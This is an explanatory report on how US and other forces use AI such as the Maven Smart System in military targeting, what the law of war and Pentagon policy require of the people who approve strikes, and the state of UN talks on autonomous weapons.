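# Human control of AI-assisted military targeting: preventing wrongful strikes and establishing who is responsible

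## How targets are chosen and where AI enters the process

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of this work. The software picks out objects in drone and satellite imagery, merges intelligence from many sources, ranks possible targets and drafts strike orders. Most of it is decision-support software, which gathers data and suggests targets or actions but does not itself fire a weapon. The United States is the best documented user. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments.

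In AI-assisted targeting, a person usually approves the strike. The effectiveness of that approval depends on what the person knows, how much time they have and what they can still stop. Human control is meant to prevent wrongful strikes, meaning strikes that hit people or objects protected by the law of war, whether through error or violation. When one happens anyway, investigators need to know the order of the steps to work out which of the many people, files and programs went wrong.

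*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for targeting by combined US forces, gives the fullest public description of the American steps. It is somewhat out of date. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026).

### From intelligence file to strike

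A deliberate target is one that staff choose and prepare in advance. Suppose that analysts believe a warehouse in a hostile country holds missiles.

Work on the warehouse can begin long before a war. Each regional headquarters, such as Central Command for the Middle East, keeps a database of possible targets tied to its war plans. Once analysts put the warehouse forward, they open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages with the intelligence, planning notes and legal information on that site. They have to cite their sources. In an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder should show that a building is an insurgents' weapons cache and not a general store. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the Joint Chiefs' warning, set in bold type, that carelessness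 at this stage can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by giving their own view of what the site is and how certain that identification is. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target, because the agencies lack the capacity, and reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or a possible civilian use. The commander can proceed even if the agencies express doubt. This leaves a gap, because outside analysts look hardest at sites that someone already suspects are misidentified, while a site that no one questions can be approved without their review.

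Target validation comes next. A board or similar body checks that the warehouse fits the commander's objectives and criteria, and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force). The building's use is assessed in the earlier steps, through the analysts' work on the folder and, where it happens, vetting. If the warehouse passes validation, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if commanders attach conditions. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other protected places. The list can protect only the places somebody has entered on it, so the Joint Chiefs expect staff to update it continuously.

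Before a listed target can be struck, the air, land or naval headquarters that wants to strike it must nominate it for a given period. Planners merge the nominations into one prioritized draft list. Other staff match weapons to each target and estimate the collateral damage (the likely harm to civilians and civilian property). Military lawyers advise on the law, and civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs prohibit basing a strike decision on the casualty estimate alone.

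When staff estimate what else a weapon would hit, they rely on the earlier analysis of what the target is, so the estimate will not reveal an error in that analysis. If a building identified as a warehouse is really a clinic, for example, staff could carefully calculate the danger to neighbouring houses without discovering the mistake.

The commander then approves, rejects or changes the draft list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the air planning cycle normally handles hundreds of targets, so a single approval at this level can cover many buildings. If much time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns. The unit that will carry out the strike does its own detailed planning. During operations, staff are supposed to check that striking each planned target would still serve a purpose and that its location is accurate. After the strike,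 analysts assess the physical damage, how the weapon performed, the collateral damage and whether to attack again.

For aircraft, the standard planning cycle takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of the flying day. In recent years, different headquarters have compiled much of the target list in Excel and PowerPoint files that they struggled to keep consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention version errors in these files as a risk to civilians and friendly troops, so the process already had problems before AI entered it.

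### Targets that appear during operations

When a target can't be left for three days, such as a missile launcher that has driven out of a tunnel, the Joint Chiefs prescribe dynamic targeting, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three, sensors detect something, and staff confirm what and where it is and keep it in view. The fourth step includes validation, the collateral damage estimate and approval, so one small group may do in minutes what boards and staffs would otherwise do over days.

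A dynamic target must meet the same legal standard as a deliberate one, but it can be described in less detail. It counts as ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete the first five steps by itself, with much shorter coordination. Little public information goes further than this, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

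The two routes tend to fail differently. The likely mistake with a fleeting target is misreading what a sensor shows, while a mistake about a deliberate target may have been in a database for years and been trusted by everyone who read it.

### Three kinds of AI

Computer vision software takes in an image or video frame and outputs a label, such as "vehicle," and a position. Developers train it on examples of the objects it is meant to find. In one early case from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI program, Microsoft found finer distinctions too hard and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson points out that the label "person" didn't help the military tell a fighter from a child. The algorithms have improved since, but their performance can still drop when conditions change. In *Building the Tech Coalition*,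 Probasco (2024) reports that soldiers said a change in the weather had degraded one algorithm, which developers then adjusted. Even a correct label describes only what an object looks like. Whether it is lawful to attack the object depends on who is using it and for what, which may not be visible from above.

Data-fusion software aligns radar returns, imagery, intercepted communications and existing records on one map. It can also rank the results, for example by listing targets in order of importance or available aircraft in order of how soon each could strike. The quality of a ranking depends on the records and criteria behind it. If the record for a building is outdated, the map can show the building in the right place with the wrong description, and the ranking step will not correct the error.

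Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text and generate text. They can answer questions about documents, summarise reports and propose courses of action. For example, an officer can ask for options against an armoured column and get back three, with reasons. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and describe patterns over time. Such summaries spare the reader the underlying reports, so the reader may not notice what they leave out.

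### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main targeting and command software combines all three. It grew out of a team that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created by memo in 2017 to bring AI into operations. The team, run by Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, became known as Project Maven. Its initial problem was that drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

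Google was an early partner in Maven. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company withdrew in 2018. It has since agreed to supply AI for classified Pentagon networks. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main industry partner and built the Maven Smart System. "Maven" alone strictly refers to the wider program, which includes separate computer vision work that feeds the system.

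Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since. Manson compares the screen to "Google Earth for war." It shows a map with white dots, each carrying coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. In live video, a yellow box appears around each object that computer vision has detected. An operator can select a box, see which aircraft or guns are near, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

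Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that all of this used to take "eight or nine systems" (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). People moved detections from one system to the next by hand. Retyping coordinates is a well-known source of errors, so ending these manual transfers probably prevents some, but it also removes occasions when another person had to look at the target. CSIS concludes that the system speeds decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its supporting figures measure only speed and staffing, not error rates.

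Users reach the language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Until 2026 the platform used Anthropic's Claude, which the two companies agreed in November 2024 to bring to classified networks. Accounts of what Claude does in the system vary. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants that use military data. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports. Some of the public evidence comes from Palantir's own demonstrations, including a 2023 video of a hypothetical scenario, so it is safer to read Klare's account as a description of what the software can do than as a record of what officers did with it in Iran.

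Manson reports, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. In the war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A missile also hit a school in Minab that day. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. If these figures are even roughly right, the software can prepare targets much faster than US forces strike them, and the scarce resource becomes the attention of the people who check them.

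In 2026 a contract dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove Claude from products they use for Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Other companies have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. An investigator therefore has to establish which model was running on the date of a particular strike.

The system is meant to be permanent. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year, in September. Feinberg moved oversight to Stanley's office and put the Army in charge of the contracts. According to Bloomberg (2026), he also expected the new status to bring rigorous testing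 standards and clear lines of accountability for performance.

By then every regional command was using the system. The number of users is less clear. Manson reported more than 25,000 accounts at the end of March 2026. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users, starting from 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The lower figure looks better founded because it isn't extrapolated from the vendor's growth rate.

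### Scarlet Dragon

Much of the case for the system's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters. The corps began Scarlet Dragon in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in its basement and now holds it three times a year. Soldiers and software developers work through the whole targeting sequence together: finding possible targets, identifying them, filtering out the unlawful ones, setting priorities, assigning targets to units and firing at practice targets. The first trial of the Maven system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Developers then revised the software in 90-day cycles, testing each revision in an exercise.

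The most widely quoted result comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed participants and watched a development exercise in June 2023. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000 people.

The result is impressive but narrow. It compares staff numbers and pace in an exercise with those in a war, and does not measure how often either group picked the wrong target. The larger number in the 100-to-1 ratio also depends on who counts as part of the cell. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has described the 2003 effort as six months of planning by 50 to 100 people for about 1,000 targets. He and Probasco are presumably counting different parts of the operation.

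Army leaders have since set themselves a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people met that goal, with one person on each decision and no breaks, each decision would get 72 seconds. That might be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it seems too short to establish what a building is used for from old reports and recent imagery, unless somebody had done the checking earlier.

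### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish between having a human in, on, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of human-in-the-loop weapons that Human Rights Watch used in 2012, which describes them as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may have a human on the loop or out of the loop.

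The same equipment can allow more than one arrangement for human control. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that the US military fielded in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles automatically if their operators switch that mode on, with no change to the hardware.

They also describe single steps better than whole systems. The Maven Smart System is a human-in-the-loop system by the usual account, and an artillery strike that passes through it looks like this:

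| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Scans imagery, boxes and labels an object | Nothing |
| Review of the label | Displays the box | An analyst accepts or rejects it |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks available units | An operator selects one |
| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Transmission | Sends the target data and fire order to the artillery unit | Nothing more, once the commander has approved |

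A person decides at three of these steps, and software handles the other two. Automating the last step is fairly harmless, since the software only passes on what a commander has already decided. Automating the first deserves more thought, because an analyst who works from the boxes the software has flagged may never look at the rest of the picture, where there might be signs of civilian use.

The Pentagon seems to be moving more targeting steps from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control. According to Amoussou's summary of Bloomberg's report, a human operator has initiated each action until now, but under the 2026 doctrine AI could start some parts of the targeting process itself while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. Both accounts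 can be true, because a commander may approve every strike while software determines which sites get a file, which files analysts spend time on and which reach the commander first.

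## What law and military policy require of the person who approves a strike

No treaty requires a person to approve every strike. The law of war places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but lets armed forces organise the work as they see fit. The Pentagon has a policy on human judgment in the use of force, but it applies to weapons and mostly doesn't cover programs that suggest targets. States at the United Nations have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 and still haven't decided whether new rules should be binding. So a commander who approves targets from the Maven Smart System works mostly under rules that governments wrote before such software existed.

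### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The fullest version of those rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that more than 170 states have joined. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, under which the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The same article bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

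Article 52 has a two-part test for objects. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." The warehouse in the earlier example passes the test while it holds missiles. If the missiles were removed last month and a furniture company moved in, it probably fails, even though the target folder was accurate when an analyst wrote it.

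Article 52 also requires the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, a house or a place of worship, is not contributing to military action. This presumption protects a building only if somebody on the attacking side has a reason to doubt the information in its target folder.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Neither article sets a ratio of harm to advantage. The American casualty threshold only determines who approves a strike, so a strike below it can still be disproportionate.

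Most of an approver's practical duties come from Article 57, on precautions. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the commander who signs and at least some of the staff who prepare the file. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian and has no special protection. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, the attack has to stop. The treaty doesn't limit this last duty to planners, so it can also apply to a pilot or an operator who sees children in the yard of a targeted house.

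Article 57 does not mention a signature or an approval step. An armed force could have a person approve every strike and still violate the article if that person had no feasible way to verify the target and the staff had not verified it earlier.

### What binds the United States

The United States signed Additional Protocol I in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is bound by the treaties it has joined and by customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. It accepts distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions as binding, although their details are disputed. The Pentagon instructs its forces to apply all three in its *Law of War Manual*.

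When the Pentagon first issued its Law of War Manual in 2015, its lawyers rejected the idea that customary international law requires commanders to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, a position that mattered a great deal for misidentified buildings. The Pentagon reversed that position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An American approver now starts from roughly the same presumption as a British one, although the manual is the Pentagon's own statement of the law and the Pentagon can revise it again.

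### What "feasible" means when there is time

Two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on landmines and on incendiary weapons, define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The United States has ratified both protocols. The manual applies a similar standard to attacks in general. It lists factors to weigh, including the effect on the mission, the risk to one's own forces, the time and money required, and how much the precaution is likely to help civilians.

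If a missile launcher will be back in its tunnel in ten minutes, those factors may allow little more than a second look at the video. They allow more checks on a deliberate target. Staff who have had weeks can compare new imagery with old, look the site up on public maps, ask a second analyst who hasn't seen the first one's conclusion, and find out when anyone last confirmed the building's use. These checks take a few hours at most and don't put troops at risk, so it is hard to see how a planner could call them infeasible for one building.

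A list of a thousand targets is a harder case. Military considerations do count, and a military might argue that completely rechecking every entry would delay the campaign and lose the element of surprise. But the attacker largely chooses how many targets to prepare and when to begin, so it partly creates its own time pressure. The law has no formula for this, but feasibility seems better read as covering the entire period of preparation. On that reading, an approver who has 72 seconds per target can rely on checks that others made last week, but the force as a whole can't plead a lack of time if it had months to check the targets and didn't.

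In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign said that commanders must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence on potential targets. They must also have their forces use the available technical means to identify targets properly. The committee added that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures does not necessarily prove them inadequate. A single wrongful strike is therefore weak evidence that precautions were legally inadequate, and an investigator needs to know how the system performed on the other targets.

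Lawyers also judge the approver's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, not in hindsight. That information arguably includes what the staff could have learned by opening a recent satellite image, even if nobody opened it.

### Why the duties fall on people

The Pentagon's manual treats distinction and proportionality as obligations of persons, not weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on autonomous weapons by diplomats in the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), takes the same position. It states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

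Proportionality requires someone to judge whether the harm they expect from a strike would be excessive compared with the advantage they anticipate. Software can estimate the harm, but nobody can put it under a duty, order it to account for itself or punish it. An approver may use its output as evidence, like a report from a junior analyst, and whether that was reasonable depends on what the approver knew about its reliability. The system's recommendation doesn't discharge the approver's duty to verify. Separate legal tests determine whether a particular commander is guilty or a state must pay.

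The fact that people hold these duties does not settle when they must act. A commander might meet the duties by setting tight conditions in advance for a weapon that then fires at incoming missiles over open sea without further human approval. Governments that agree entirely on human responsibility can therefore still disagree on whether a person must approve each strike.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

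The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as if it did. The American delegation told the UN expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the function. It also said that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to switch on an autonomous system may have exercised enough judgment. The directive also contains a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, which would make little sense if it banned them.

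That procedure is a senior review. Three of the Pentagon's top officials must approve a covered system before formal development begins, and there is a second approval at the same level before it reaches the field. They look at whether the design allows for human judgment, whether the system can complete or break off an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and whether testing has shown that it works against an adapting enemy. Lawyers must review the weapon too. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Several kinds of system don't need it at all:

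| System | What the person does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile | Selects the target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a base or ship against sudden or massed attack | Watches and can intervene | Not required, provided it does not select people as targets |
| Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | Activates the weapon within set limits | Required twice |
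| Software that is not part of a weapon system | Depends on the unit's own procedures | Directive does not apply |

The last row bears on whether the directive covers Maven. Arguably it does, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system mentions autonomy for cueing potential targets to operators and for prioritising selected ones, which is much of what the Maven Smart System does. The Pentagon also defines a weapon system broadly, as weapons together with the related equipment they need to function. If targeting software sends a fire order straight to an artillery unit, the software and the guns could plausibly count as one system.

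The other reading is stronger because the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven is command software that serves many weapons but contains none. The directive might therefore cover a vision algorithm when it runs on an armed drone and cues the drone's operator, but not when the same algorithm runs on a server and fills in a map at headquarters.

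Even if the directive covered Maven, the system would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review as long as an operator selects each target. It would have to meet the directive's general requirements for realistic testing, training, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements are useful, but none of them defines how much time or information an approver needs, or obliges anyone to measure how often approvers catch a wrong target.

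A directive is also only policy, and the Secretary of Defense can change it without a vote. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 added yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A new text may go unpublished, as the 2026 targeting doctrine did, so anyone who drafts a rule around the 2023 wording should first check for a notice of change to Congress.

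### Congress and the 2026 AI strategy

Congress's first steps towards requiring human approval by law concern nuclear weapons. The 2025 act states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues would have gone further by denying federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Neither covers a conventional strike on a building. A bill that did would have to define the act of approval, because the process the Pentagon already describes would satisfy a statute that required only "a human decision".

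In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI throughout the department. One of the strategy's lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not impose limits beyond the law. Where those terms apply, the content of the law matters more, because the supplier can no longer add its own restrictions.

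One American commitment does cover decision-support software, because it applies to military AI generally. The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. Endorsers undertake to train people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits, and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The declaration is the closest thing to an international standard for people who approve AI-suggested targets, but it isn't legally binding and has no inspection or complaints procedure.

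### Britain, Israel and China

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I. In a 2022 policy paper on military AI, its Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. British policy is about as flexible as the American directive, though the ministry has also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

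Israel, like the United States, is not a party to the Protocol but accepts its basic duties as customary law. In response to press reports about the Lavender program in 2024, its military described such systems as tools for analysts, who must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own additional restrictions. As described, this policy is stricter than Directive 3000.09 because it requires a separate human examination of the target, not just a design that allows for human judgment. However, outsiders cannot read the internal orders behind the statement or see how units apply them.

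China has joined the Protocol and has called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but the definition it gave the UN experts in 2022 is extremely narrow. An unacceptable weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a weapon that can be switched off, or any decision-support system.

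### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop a decision, and they last adopted a protocol in 2003. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others blocked any move towards binding measures that year. Two years later, the parties gave the expert group the more modest task of agreeing on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

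By December 2025 the group had a fairly detailed draft. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it: a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target and the number of engagements, a way to switch the weapon off in time, and a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters. States should train operators and take measures against automation bias. They would also need effective internal procedures to investigate incidents that may involve violations.

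The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others had by then removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They had also narrowed the text to refer only to the law of war, where earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole. For investigators, the loss of traceability is probably the worst of these changes, because they need a record of what the system did to reconstruct a strike.

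The remaining agreed requirement is human control and judgment, but governments disagree on how much it adds. Before the adoption, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A week later, at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control important and wanted each state to choose its form. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining issues.

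In October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's parties to move to negotiations on "an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The equivalent resolution a year earlier had only asked the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

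The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty, because "an instrument" can be voluntary. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. By the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98, including states that were only open to the idea. Both counts show a large bloc, but its size made little difference under consensus rules.

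Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee of the review conference, had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The conference closed on 21 November without that mandate because the United States, Russia and others opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is done. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both have a point, since the experts now have an instrument to write, but the states that prevented a binding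 mandate can still block a binding protocol.

Even a binding protocol on these lines would probably not cover the software behind most AI-assisted strikes. The GGE on LAWS draft describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Maven has no weapon of its own, and a person intervenes when a commander approves each target from it. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) makes the same distinction, listing American operations in Iran and Israeli ones in Gaza under "military AI more broadly", apart from autonomous weapons.

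Changes to the wording could still alter which systems the draft covers. In September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended use. On that reading, a network that links target-selection software to armed drones might count as an autonomous weapon if it could complete an attack alone, even if the unit's orders required a commander's approval every time. The draft's duty to guard against automation bias would then apply to it. A headquarters that keeps the software and the weapons separate, with an officer passing targets from one to the other, would have no such duty under the draft, although that officer is the person most exposed to the bias.

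## Deciding which steps must be left to a person

The law doesn't specify at which step a person must act, so whoever writes the rule has to choose. A rule can require a person to nominate (put forward) a target, validate it, authorise the strike, or be able to abort it. "Human in the loop" guarantees only that a person authorises the strike, and many of the arguments over the phrase are about the other steps.

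### What each requirement prevents and costs

If only people may nominate targets, every target begins with someone who had a reason to suspect the site and can later explain that reason. The list is also limited to what analysts can propose, so people at later steps aren't overwhelmed with files. But analysts can't watch all the footage, so they will miss some targets. The US military seems to have given up some of this control already. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, it relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran. Human nomination also doesn't fix the problem of old records, which people wrote too.

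Validation can reveal that the supposed warehouse is a clinic, but only if the rule requires evidence other than the recommendation itself. Checking that evidence takes analysts' time, and more targets take more of it. If a thorough check took three hours, the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day would require 1,020 hours of work a day, or about 130 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Three hours is a guess, and some sites would need specialists, but the total looks modest compared with the size of the 2003 targeting cell.

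A commander who authorises each strike can refuse one that is lawful but unwise, and can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. But the commander usually relies on the file to identify the building, so authorisation rarely catches a misidentification. Authorisation also requires a working link to the weapon, and a force that insists on authorisation gives up some of the advantages militaries hope to gain without it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to promote the law of war, lists these advantages as faster attacks, weapons that keep working when the enemy jams communications, and more drones than there are operators to fly them.

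The power to abort lets a person respond to changes between approval and impact, such as a bus stopping outside the building. It requires someone to keep watching and a weapon that an operator can still divert or disarm after launch, which rules out an artillery shell. If aborting is the only step left to a person, the supervisor is only on the loop, and the attack goes ahead whenever they are distracted or unsure.

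### The case for a human decision on every strike

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, makes the broadest case. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he proposes a treaty that would prohibit taking lives without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force. He would count a system as an autonomous weapon if it automated either the "target" or the "engage" step of the targeting cycle without direct human control. This definition is broader than the one in the draft at the United Nations, which covers only systems that can do both. His ban could therefore cover software that selects targets by itself, even if a person fires the weapon.

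His legal argument is that the law of war consists of rules for people to interpret. One such rule is that civilians lose their protection while they participate directly in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief loses protection if he is taking them to the enemy but not if he wants to sell them, and the two cases could look identical on video.

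The ICRC agrees that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, but it doesn't demand that a person approve every strike. In its 2026 paper, it argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must first assess every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its use, whatever might trigger it. This is manageable for a weapon that reacts only to enemy radars, but close to impossible for one that attacks buildings or ordinary vehicles, because whether they are lawful targets changes with their use. The legal argument therefore supports requiring a person to decide on each strike against buildings or ordinary vehicles, but not against a warship.

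Another argument for human involvement is that if a machine selects and attacks the wrong people, there may be nobody whom a court or the public can fairly hold responsible. This problem is known as the responsibility gap. Having a named person approve the attack may not close the gap, because it is hard to fairly blame someone who had only a few seconds and a misleading file. Asaro accepts this, and says that designing a system that makes people decide under such conditions is itself irresponsible. He considers human involvement necessary, but says the person also needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result.

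According to the argument from dignity, it is wrong for a machine process to determine who dies, however accurate it is. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous killing also dehumanises those who carry it out, because it makes violence routine and erodes their moral restraint. Sharkey (2018) also opposes autonomous weapons but warns against relying on dignity alone, since the concept is ambiguous and other weapons violate it too.

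Sharkey's caution seems right. Shelling a map reference is no more respectful of the people there than a strike chosen by an algorithm, and a 72-second approval hardly seems to recognise a person's worth. The argument about restraint is more concrete. As the ICRC pointed out in 2021, a person may decide not to use force even when it would be lawful. A commander can let a retreating column go, for example, for reasons outside the rules of engagement. Requiring a person to authorise force preserves this possibility, provided that they can really refuse.

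Machine-learning systems can also be unpredictable. Even their developers often can't say which features of an image produced a label, and a system that keeps learning in the field may change after lawyers have reviewed it. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An approval step is a weak remedy for such a weapon, because the approver doesn't understand it either. A person can do more with decision-support software, because its output is a claim about the world that somebody can check before anyone acts on it. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC therefore tells users to compare such outputs with all other reasonably available intelligence and never to make them the sole basis for a legal judgment.

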